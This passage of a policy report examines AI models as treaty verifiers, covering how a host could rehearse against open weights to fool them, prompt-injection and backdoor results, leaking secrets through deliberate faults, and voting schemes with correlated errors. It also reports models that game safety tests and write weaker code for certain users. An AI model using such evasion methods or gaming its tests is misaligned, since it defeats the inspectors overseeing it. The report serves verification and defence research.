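If the host will have its own copy of the verifier's weights anyway, withholding them from the public doesn't stop the host from rehearsing against the verifier, and both sides lose the help of outsiders.

Gmail shows both effects of publication. It used a small neural network called Magika, whose weights Google had published, to identify the type of each attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, used the published weights to find small changes to files that would mislead Magika. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases, and with Google's permission they got malware past the whole system. They then helped Google build and install a stronger version. A well-resourced attacker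 who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time. Publication made both the attack and the repair easier, but the repair depended on the attackers reporting what they had found, which a host planning to cheat would not do.

### How well models resist an opponent who has the weights

Most of the evidence concerns prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the material a model reads. *SecPO* (October 2026) describes a way to train models to ignore such instructions. After this training, a Llama model with 8 billion weights still followed them in 5.8% of tests under one attack that uses the weights, and in 10.6% under another. The rates with an older training method were 8.7% and 9.7%, so the new method did better than the older one against only one of the two attacks. SecPO was not designed for opponents who hold the weights.

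A host that rehearses can discard the records that don't fool the verifier and submit one that does, so a 6% failure rate that might be tolerable in an office assistant is more serious here. If the host prepared 50 records and each had an independent 5.8% chance of fooling the verifier, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.942⁵⁰, or about 95%.

Models vary widely in how well they resist planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models this way, without knowing which model they were attacking. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But attacks on every model kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate, so a patient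 attacker could expect to succeed eventually even against the most resistant one.

Models that act as judges are more similar to a treaty verifier. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) tested an automated attack that worked without access to the weights. It succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and open models were generally more vulnerable than private ones.

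Maloyan also examined a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights in which someone had planted hidden behaviours. Searches with full access to the weights found text that set off a planted behaviour about 99% of the time. Attempts to reconstruct the original triggers scored 17%, against a baseline of 14%. This is one small, old model, but the result is discouraging for the inspector, because a cheating host needs only some input that works, while an inspector who wants to know what the other side planted has to find the original trigger.

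*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested protected chatbots against an automated attacker that spent 500 rounds trying to extract secrets. The strongest defences that relied on a model's own judgement failed after 247 to 277 rounds. A fixed output filter let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This result should reassure a host worried about leaks, but an output filter does nothing to prevent a false clearance.

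A host could describe a forbidden run misleadingly instead of planting instructions, and these experiments don't show how often that would work. Cankaya lists the robustness of AI inspectors among the open research questions.

### The auditor-in-a-box prototype

The auditor-in-a-box prototype, released in 2026, uses an open model inside a trusted execution environment. Its designers want the model to be open enough for both sides to examine. According to *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, its main intended use is to let an AI company monitor conversations with its chatbot for agreed dangers while customers can confirm that the company is not looking for anything else. The designers also mention treaty verification as a possible use.

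Both parties first write and sign a plan that lists which data go in, which open model reads them and under what instructions, which ordinary programs run, and what comes out. Any change needs new signatures from both. The trusted execution environment issues a signed statement that lets each side check that it is running the published program. The parties encrypt their data so that only the environment can read them. Before running a query, the program checks that the query falls within the plan. It releases only the agreed output, and a log records the signatures and verdicts without the underlying data.

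In the worked example, a user uploads a batch of chat messages, and a fictional AI company may ask only what share of the conversations concern work. The model sorts the conversations, and the company receives the totals. The program enforces a minimum group size of three so that a total cannot identify one person.

The designers assume that each party will try to learn more than the plan allows, or to mislead the model, but does not want to be caught. Neither party can read the other's data, watch the computation or alter the program unnoticed. The designers trust the hardware, and they trust the model to classify ordinary inputs correctly, but they allow that a party may design inputs to deceive it. They also accept that each party can test inputs on an identical copy of the model for as long as it likes. They call this a major difficulty, because a party could arrive at the inspection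 with an input it already knows will deceive the model.

The prototype runs its example plans on real protected hardware, but it is only a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sides' data, and no real opponent has tried to break it. Cankaya doubts that rival states would rely on such hardware, because they would have to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments as well as their own.

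To make rehearsal harder, the designers suggest choosing the model at random and letting each side add a private filter. The verifier has no secret key, but each measure works somewhat like one because the host can't know that part of the system in advance.

### Drawing the model at random

The plan could include several approved models, and the two sides could draw one when the inspection starts, using random numbers that neither can choose. The designers argue that a deceptive record would then have to fool every approved model.

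That is true only if the host wants to be certain of success. Suppose the list has m models and a prepared record fools each of them with probability q. The draw picks each model with probability 1/m, so the record's chance of success is

(1/m) × q + … + (1/m) × q = q,

with m terms in the sum. The length of the list cancels out. If q is 10%, the record succeeds 10% of the time whether the list has two models or twenty.

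Fooling all the models is much harder than fooling one. If a record has an independent chance q of fooling each of m models, its chance of fooling them all is qᵐ, or one in 100,000 for five models when q is one in ten. But a host with copies of all the models can keep making new records until one fools them all, so that it no longer matters which model is drawn. This takes 1/qᵐ attempts on average.

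| Models on the list | Average attempts to fool all of them, independent weaknesses | The same, if 1% of records exploit a weakness that all the models share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100 |

In both columns, a new record has a 10% chance of getting past any one model. At one attempt per second, 100,000 attempts take about 28 hours. Ten billion take about 317 years, or about four months on a thousand machines. But if the models share even a rare weakness, the host needs only about 100 attempts, and adding more models barely increases that number.

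Real models share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models and in 21 of their 41 scenarios. When they reran successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the less resistant Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. A host would therefore do better to prepare its attacks on the most resistant model on the list. In Maloyan's tests, up to 62.6% of attacks carried over from one open model to another.

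These figures make it possible to estimate the success of a record prepared for only one model. If it always fools that model and fools each of the others with probability t, its chance under a random draw is

(1 + (m − 1)t) / m.

With five models, this is 20% if there is no carry-over and between 55% and 85% if t is between 44% and 81%. The true figures might be somewhat lower, because competitors could adapt what worked on one model for use on others, which may have inflated the carry-over.

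A weak model on the list can also reduce protection. Of 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one model, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus. Picking between the two at random with equal odds would let through about 28%. Using Opus every time would stop more of these attacks, but a host that expected only Opus would have prepared for it. Having all the models vote would avoid relying on a single pick, but weaknesses they share would still affect the result.

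Choosing the model at random may still deter a host that has to avoid being caught even once. Cankaya argues that deterrence works when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Suppose each of the host's deceptive records fools four of the five listed models. One record passes 80% of the time, but if the host has ten and the two sides draw a model separately for each, all ten pass only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Random choice stops helping once the host finds records that fool all five.

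### Private filters

Each side could also screen the model's inputs for deception with its own filter, which the other side couldn't inspect. The inspector's filter would screen the host's records, and the host's filter would screen the inspector's questions. Because the host would never have seen the inspector's filter, it couldn't practice deceiving an exact copy.

Secrecy of this kind can help. When Nasr and colleagues tested defences for Magika, which Gmail uses, they assumed that Google could keep a small part of the system secret. But Google runs Gmail on its own machines, whereas an inspector's filter would run in the host's building, so the inspector would have to hide it from the owner of the machine. The host would also have no way to certify the filter, even though the filter would read its secrets.

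The prototype's designers suggest that a filter should only be able to read the data and return very little information. A filter that can only pass or flag each record adds at most one bit per record to what the inspector could learn. Flags would also have to count toward the cap on alarms.

The host must not learn too much from the filter's answers either. If it sees a separate answer for each of 1,000 records, it gets 1,000 chances per inspection to work out what the filter detects. That is several times the roughly 250 rounds that weakened the strongest defences in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. If inspections were quarterly and each gave one combined answer, the host would get only four chances a year, but the inspector would know only that something was suspicious, not which record to question.

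There is a modest precedent for an inspected party accepting material it can't read. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the test prompts that an outside evaluator used. Google DeepMind staff expected hiding the prompts to matter most in cybersecurity evaluations and those run by governments. However, a company can accept hidden test prompts more easily than a state can accept a hidden program that reads its secret logs.

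### Retraining after the host's examination

The host could study one version of the verifier before the two sides train another from the same code and data, with fresh random numbers. The host would not have the second version's weights before the inspection, but it would still learn something from the first, since a backdoor in the shared data would probably appear in both. After the inspection, the two sides could reveal the random numbers, and the host could repeat the training to confirm that nobody had added anything.

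Retraining a model from a new random starting point does not reliably stop attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks prepared on one version of Magika could still fool a version retrained this way.

A host that has the code and data can also train its own versions to practice on. By the earlier estimate, about a thousand chips can fine-tune a model with 30 billion weights on a billion tokens in 7.5 minutes, so they could make 300 versions in about 38 hours. If one fixed record fooled all 300, the host could apply the same 3/n rule that the inspector uses to judge a clean test record, and be 95% confident that the record would fool at least 99% of new versions made the same way.

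Training each version from scratch might make the versions differ more, and it would make practice require far more computing. But the two sides would need the same amount of computing for every new verifier, and a full training run for a model of that size could take them 78 days. They could instead let the inspector add some secret training data, so that the host could not make accurate practice versions. But the host could not check the secret data for a backdoor, and checking for backdoors was a main reason for showing it the weights.

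### Fixing the records before choosing the model

The host should hand over the hashes of its records before the two sides draw a model from the list or draw the random numbers for a new one. Otherwise, the host could edit its records after learning the result, and the draw would be of little use.

Rowstron's system does part of this, since the host hashes its files before the audit. Any deceptive text must already be in those files, where it remains as evidence. If the host leaves a file out of the search results and the AI model later opens it, the system can detect the omission and stop the audit. But in the version Rowstron tested, the host supplies the account for the AI model, so it knows which model to prepare for before it hashes the files. A treaty would have to require the host to hash its files before it learns which model will be used.

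In Cankaya's design, the host commits to its records much earlier. Devices on the data centre's network links hash the traffic as the work happens, and the inspector receives only the hashes. The inspector can later demand a random sample of the original data, and a missing or altered record counts as a failed check. The host would have to build any deception into the traffic at the time, without knowing which parts the inspector would choose or which model would read them. It would also have less freedom to invent a record afterwards, because the hashes come from real traffic.

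Under this order, if an ambiguous log entry causes a false alarm, an honest host can no longer correct the entry and has to explain it instead. The order also doesn't stop a host that rehearsed against the whole list before handing over the hashes.

### Reading old records with later models

A host can practice evading any model it can obtain, but not one that hasn't been built yet. Cankaya therefore proposes letting inspectors re-examine old records with newer software. To avoid getting caught, a cheating host would have to predict what that software will detect.

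Dziemian and colleagues provide some evidence that this could work. When they reran their collection of 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. But newer models won't necessarily be harder to fool. Across the models in the competition, the correlation between general ability and resistance to attacks was weak and not statistically significant.

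If each new examination had an independent 30% chance of catching a deceptive record, the record would go undetected through five of them only 17% of the time. The host would have to weigh that risk before starting the forbidden run. But discovery two years later would not undo the training, and by then the host might have gained whatever it wanted from the model.

The host would also have to store its secret records for years and protect them from theft. A treaty would need to treat lost records as a serious failure, or a host could destroy the evidence whenever a better model appeared. Each new examination gives the inspector more answers, which would have to count toward the limit on what it can learn. And if both sides must approve each later model, a host with something to hide could reject any model that might expose it.

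## Using several verifiers whose answers are combined

If the two sides never approve the same model, each could bring its own verifier, and they could run all the verifiers on the same records and compare the answers before anything leaves the room. Neither side then has to trust the other's model. No answer from the inspector's model can leave the room unchecked, and the inspector can refuse to accept "compliant" unless its own model agrees.

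### Three machines in one sealed room

Cankaya's draft design for such a room has at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The clusters come from different suppliers and use different hardware and software. They sit inside the host's data centre, cut off from outside networks, and might fit into three server racks.

The inspector uses a one-way link to send in the hashes of the records it wants examined, and the host supplies the records. Optical splitters, which in their simplest form are glass fibres fused together, copy every input to all three clusters. Each cluster checks the records against the hashes, repeats the computation they describe, and determines whether it was allowed. The clusters then compare results. If the results match, both sides receive the result. If they don't, nothing leaves the room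 and an investigation begins.

Both sides have to trust the splitters and one-way links, but these contain no chips, and either side can examine one in a laboratory. The host also receives the outgoing light signal and resends it with its own transmitter, in batches or at random times. This removes anything the inspector's cluster may have hidden in the signal's timing or wavelength. The inspector gets a copy of what the host sent so it can confirm that the message is unchanged. Cankaya calls the design a working draft, and the cross-checking still needs engineering tests and trial attacks.

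Cankaya expects the three outputs to be identical, which is reasonable when the clusters repeat a fixed calculation with one right answer. But three different models judging what a job was for will sometimes disagree even if nobody has tampered with them. Suppose each model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of honest records, and their errors are independent. All three would agree on an honest record 0.98³ + 0.02³, or 94.1%, of the time, so disagreements would trigger investigations of about 59 in every 1,000 honest records. On a real violation, they would agree only 73% of the time. The clusters could all run the same model to avoid this, but then both sides would again have to trust one model.

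### How a disagreement can leak a secret

The inspector's cluster can leak a secret, such as whether the host uses a certain training method, by deliberately raising a false alarm. The alarm itself never leaves the room, but the other two clusters return "compliant", so the room releases no verdict. The inspector can learn the secret from the missing verdict.

Cankaya counts one leaked bit for each deliberate fault and proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum rate of faults. But if up to three faults are allowed in 1,000 checks, the pattern of failed checks could leak about 27 bits to the inspector.

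The host's cluster can also misuse disagreement by contradicting the other two whenever they are about to report a violation. This leaks nothing, but it stops the accusation from reaching the inspector, who therefore has to treat a missing verdict as a reason for suspicion.

### Three ways to combine the answers

Two sides that want a verdict on every record need a rule for combining several answers into one. They could clear a record only if every model returns "compliant". This eases the inspector's fear of a false clearance, since its own model can block one, but that model can also trigger an accusation against the host on any record. If an accusation instead requires every model to return "violation", the inspector's model can't trigger one alone, but the host's model can block any accusation. Under majority voting, neither side's model can decide the verdict alone.

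Existing measurements show the same trade-off. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers, all built on one language model, to label speakers in city council meetings. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision, with 7% of the labels wrong. Accepting a label from either of two gave the highest recall, finding 85.4% of the target speakers. A majority vote of all three gave the best balance of precision and recall.

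A forum comment suggests how this could work for an AI auditor. Five startups in five countries would each produce a model, and information would leave only by majority vote. If each model catches 90% of violations independently, the chance that at least three of the five catch one is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905 ≈ 99.1%.

The same calculation with 2% in place of 90% gives a false accusation rate of about 0.008%. The majority is therefore much better than any one model on both counts.

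If the host has captured two of the five verifiers, by bribery or a backdoor, so that they always clear it, a majority will report a violation only when all three of the others catch it. That happens 0.9³, or 72.9%, of the time. If the inspector has captured two so that they always accuse, a majority will accuse an honest host whenever any of the other three makes a mistake. That happens 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of the time.

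| Votes needed to accuse | Violations caught | Honest records accused | Caught, if the host has captured two | Accused, if the inspector has captured two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five (unanimity to clear) | 99.999% | 9.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Three of five (majority) | 99.1% | 0.008% | 72.9% | 5.9% |
| Five of five (unanimity to accuse) | 59.0% | about 3 in a billion | 0% | 0.0008% |

Majority voting also limits leaks. If the inspector captures two of the five models, they can change the verdict on an honest record only when one of the other three errs, so they can't reliably send a signal on a record of their choice. Either side would fully control the verdict if it captured three models. The five countries may not be independent of each other, since several could be allies of one rival.

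Li and Hai (2026) show in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that the best number of votes to require depends on how common violations are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a majority is not always the best rule. Suppose one record in 100 is a violation, and a false clearance does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. In the five-model example, requiring two votes to report a violation instead of three would halve the expected harm. But two captured models could then accuse the host regardless of the evidence, so the host would probably insist on three.

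### Do different models make different mistakes?

The 99.1% figure assumes that the verifiers err independently, which language models do not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

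Later studies also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine of its models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

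A common way to express the loss is the effective number of independent votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent votes. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 1.8 votes.

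Using models from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Across six leading models, Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between companies, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. When they paired strong models with weaker ones, the correlation was only 0.07. Adding five small open-weight models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independent votes don't necessarily produce a better verdict if the new voters are often wrong. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90% to 91.5%, while the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%.

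Some shared errors come from a shared convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science problems on which all the models on a panel agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. In one, all four models gave the energy of a reaction per mole, the usual unit in chemistry, when the expected answer was per gram. Treaty verifiers could fail in the same way if all five had learned from ordinary engineering records that each job in a log is a separate training run. They would all clear the five linked jobs in the earlier example, and the inspector could wrongly take their agreement as strong evidence.

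### The five-model example with shared errors

Li and Hai offer a way to redo the calculation. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject a piece of work, including program code with planted faults. Their theory gives each model a score on each case,

Zᵢ = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ.

W is a random number that all the models share, and εᵢ is one specific to model i. A model errs when its score falls below a cutoff, chosen to match that model's own error rate. The errors are independent when ρ is 0, and the models nearly always err together when ρ is close to 1. Li and Hai measured a ρ of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families and a typical ρ of 1.00 between repeated runs of the same model, so asking one verifier five times adds almost nothing.

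Setting ρ to 0.6 for the five treaty verifiers changes the results as follows.

| Three votes of five needed to accuse | Independent errors | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 99.1% | 93.5% |
| Honest records accused | 0.008% | 0.76% |
| Violations caught, if the host has captured two models | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| Honest records accused, if the inspector has captured two | 5.9% | 4.8% |

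The majority is still better than one model, which catches 90% of violations and falsely accuses 2% of honest records, but it loses more than half of the expected gain in detection, and false accusations are almost a hundred times as common as expected. Adding models would not restore the gain, because even an unlimited number would catch only 95.1% of violations and falsely accuse 0.4% of honest records. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that if some situations make most of a committee wrong together, adding members cannot correct the result in those situations.

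The results with captured models improve slightly, because the three remaining models are more likely to be right or wrong together. Several models therefore protect better against a few dishonest ones than against mistakes they all make.

These figures are probably optimistic for a treaty. At a 10% error rate, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.3, well below the 0.56 measured among the three leading models. That measurement also covers only accidental errors, whereas a host that can rehearse will look for records that fool most of the models at once.

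One advantage of separate verifiers here is that the host doesn't have to approve the inspector's model. The inspector could therefore keep the model's weights secret, and the host could rehearse only against the other verifiers. As with a private filter, this works only if the host cannot look inside the inspector's cluster, which Cankaya relies on guards and sensors to prevent.

The two sides can also choose models that fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by measuring how well a file-compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's, after correcting for how often each character appeared. In the least similar fifth of pairs, a measure of shared failure was 48% lower than in the most similar fifth. The similarity test needs only ordinary text from each model,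 so a side could submit samples without showing its weights. But it predicts shared errors only loosely, and a party could train its model to write differently without changing its judgement. The two sides would learn more by running all the models on staged records with known answers and counting the errors they share.

### When opposed models deadlock

A sceptic could object that the host will bring a model that nearly always reports compliance, and the inspector will bring one that nearly always reports a violation. The two models would then disagree on almost every record, and nothing would be released from the room.

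One reply is that a deadlock does not clear the host. If the treaty gives the host credit only for records that all the clusters have cleared, the host gains nothing from a model that blocks every accusation. The inspector, however, can still use a model that blocks agreement to start investigations, each of which may expose some of the host's secrets. The two sides could reduce this risk by first testing every model on the same staged records and rejecting any that performs badly. This would exclude a model that always returns "compliant", but not one with a backdoor.

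Adding more models can also break the tie. With three models, if the two sides' models always vote against each other, the third party's model decides alone, so the verdict is only as accurate as that model. With five, the other three decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, they catch 97.2% of violations and falsely accuse 0.12% of honest records. Both arrangements make the neutral members very powerful and worth bribing. AMC Insights (2026) argues that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, but two-party treaties have rarely used one.

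A moderate bias can be useful. Suppose the host's model catches half of all violations but falsely accuses only one honest record in 1,000. An accusation would then be 500 times as likely for a violation as for an honest record, compared with 45 times for the models in the five-country example. Agreement between models with opposite biases is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two similar ones.

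AI models can differ in which side they tend to favor. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test in which two successive versions of Claude decided the same 99 disputes between consumers and online platforms. They disagreed on 11, and in ten of those the newer version ruled for the platform where the older one had ruled for the consumer. The newer version applied a higher standard of proof to whoever brought the claim. Two rival states could settle such a difference by writing the standard of proof into the treaty instead of leaving it up to each model.

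Having the models debate until they agree looks less promising. *SLMJury* (2026) found that on right-or-wrong questions, debate could spread a confident wrong verdict to a model that had been right. Its best jury of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Debate would also give a dishonest model a way to influence the others.

It is harder to decide how to handle disagreements between models that are all meant to be accurate. Cankaya notes that a mismatch does not show whether fraud, a hardware fault or poor judgement caused it. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, while dismissing them all as malfunctions would weaken deterrence. A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a host could keep its cheating within the normal rate of false alarms until the inspector learned to ignore such alarms. Another reader suspected that a host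 could also manipulate the permitted number of faults.

The three-model example supports the first objection. With 59 disagreements expected in 1,000 honest records, give or take about seven, five more from a forbidden project would not stand out. The inspector would have to investigate each disagreement, and a host might not allow that many investigations.

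## When one side is far ahead in AI

A treaty can give both sides the same right to examine a shared verifier or bring their own, but the side with better models and more experienced researchers will find faults that the other misses in the same weights. It can also hide its own work better. The weaker side knows this, so it gains little reassurance when its own search finds nothing.

Suppose each side initially sees a 20% chance that the other has planted a backdoor. The stronger side's search would find one 80% of the time, the weaker side's only 20% of the time, and neither search gives false alarms. If both searches find nothing, the stronger side's estimate falls to

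(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%,

while the weaker side's falls only to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 17%.

The stronger side worries that a verifier built by its weaker rival may miss violations or be easy to fool. But if the stronger side supplies a better one, it gives the rival a capable model.

### The gap between the United States and China

By most recent measures, the best Chinese models are two to eight months behind the best publicly available US models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Its British counterpart, UK AISI, compared models' cyber skills. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a public performance index and counted the days since a model with private weights had first reached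 the same score.

| Source | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months in cyber skills |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights released November 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

The table's figures come from different methods, so they don't prove that the gap is closing. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average since 2023. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to nine months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in the same month that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

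The gap may be wider in the work a verifier does. On a public test of fixing software bugs, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 90%. On a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 80%. Developers can't train their models on private test questions, so the private test is probably a better guide to how well each model would read unfamiliar code.

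These comparisons also leave out laboratories' private models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. A state negotiating with the United States therefore cannot tell from public releases how good the other side's tools are at hiding or finding a backdoor.

### Official tests of a rival's models

US agencies can test Chinese open-weight models closely because anyone can download them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented rather than through Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not change the model between tests. A Chinese agency could do the same with Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, but not with Claude Fable 5.2, whose weights are private.

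CAISI measured GLM-5.2's general ability, cyber skills, safeguards and resistance to instructions planted in emails or documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind worked. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the US models with private weights. The assessment has no section on planted backdoors. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of another Chinese model, covered only cyber skills.

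Evaluators have found that some models behave differently depending on who is asking or in what language. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which found that four Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the prompt presented the user as working for the US government. This looks like a backdoor, but it could also be an unintended effect of the training data.

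Testers had obvious reasons to try those languages and identities, but they would have no such reason to try an odd sequence of job names in a training log. An article in Just Security lists backdoors among the things testers can measure, which is true if they know roughly what the trigger looks like. Banerjee and Aarne consider methods for auditing models significantly underdeveloped, and the House committee warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Chinese models also went from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching US models at it within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

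Published government evaluations can therefore help in choosing a verifier that reads code well and resists planted instructions, but they give almost no evidence about whether the verifier's builder has hidden something in it.

### Four cases

The risks depend on which side is inspected and which side built the verifier.

| Host | Builder | Host's main risk | Inspector's main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
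| Stronger side | Stronger side | Giving away a capable model | A well-hidden backdoor that clears violations |
| Stronger side | Weaker side | A leak, though it has good tools to look for one | A verifier that the host can fool |
| Weaker side | Stronger side | A leak that it lacks the tools to find | Giving away a capable model |
| Weaker side | Weaker side | Little beyond honest error | False clearances, though it has good tools to look for them |

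A weaker inspector is worst off when the stronger side built the verifier and is also being inspected. The inspector has to find any backdoor that would make the verifier wrongly clear that side, hidden by people who know more than its own experts and may have tested their work against better search tools than it has. If the builder withholds the model's weights to protect its technology, the inspector can only ask the model questions.

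If the weaker inspector builds the verifier itself, it need not worry that the host planted a backdoor during training. But the host may still be able to fool the verifier. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from its task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). GLM-5.2's results suggest that Chinese models have improved since. A stronger host could also use an unreleased model to disguise violations, and the inspector would have no comparable model to test the verifier against.

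A weaker host facing the stronger side's verifier has the most reason to fear a leak, because it may be unable to work out what the model is built to find. The limit on the verifier's output helps a great deal, because it holds no matter how capable the model or its builder is. But the limit covers only the outputs the host knows about, and a more skilled builder may know of a timing or power signal that the host has overlooked.

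A stronger inspector can also learn more from the same few bits. The inspector could combine even narrow compliance data with power consumption, satellite images, hiring and publications, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The host has to consider what future systems might infer from data the inspector has stored. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can make an agreement harder to reach.

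The stronger side risks giving away its technology, because the host needs the model's weights to check for leaks. A model that can recognise a disguised training run can also write software and may be able to find security holes. Built-in safeguards would not stop the host from using these abilities, because they can be removed. The House committee estimates that removing them from one open-weight Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. If the inspector keeps the weights secret, one-word verdicts reveal little about how the model works, but the host has to rely entirely on the output limit to guard against leaks.

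When the weaker side is the host and builds the model, the stronger inspector can examine the model with better tools and invent disguises that the host may not have thought of. But this lead gives the inspector little protection against a deliberate backdoor. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant one, and the theorems on undetectable backdoors apply even to examiners with far more computing power than any state has.

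A two-way treaty that uses one verifier in both directions combines these cases. If the stronger side builds the verifier, it might secretly clear violations when the weaker side inspects and leak secrets when the weaker side is inspected. The weaker side is poorly equipped to detect either flaw. If the weaker side builds the verifier, the stronger side faces the same risks but has better tools for detecting them. This is a good argument for letting the weaker side build it, although the stronger side would then find the verifier easier to fool when inspected.

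A side that is very far ahead might refuse any such arrangement, so the two sides would never get as far as choosing a verifier. Daley, discussing an agreement to declare large training runs, argues that a state has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to become lasting and decisive. Agreement is more plausible when neither side is sure that a lead will last.

### Secret knowledge of cryptography

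Hashes and signatures protect almost every step in building and using a verifier. They show that the weights and the host's records have not changed, stop either side from choosing the random numbers, and prove who approved a training run. But they work only if neither side knows of an attack on them that the other doesn't.

For some time before December 2, 2026, the US government knew of weaknesses in cryptography that its rivals may not have known about. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that each had independently found mathematical flaws in some cryptography used on the internet while testing its unreleased models. The companies had reported the findings to the US government, which first referred to them in public on December 2. The companies named no algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

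Nobody outside this circle can tell whether the findings affect anything a treaty verifier would use. In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the three US government offices say they see no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the National Security Agency told operators of sensitive networks to remove several cryptographic methods, including some used to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the guidance does not say those methods are broken. Anthropic and OpenAI say the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses, but a rival would have to decide whether to believe them.

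In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system relied on. They published the attack. If they had kept it secret and a treaty had used HAWK, the United States might have had an advantage that its partner could not see.

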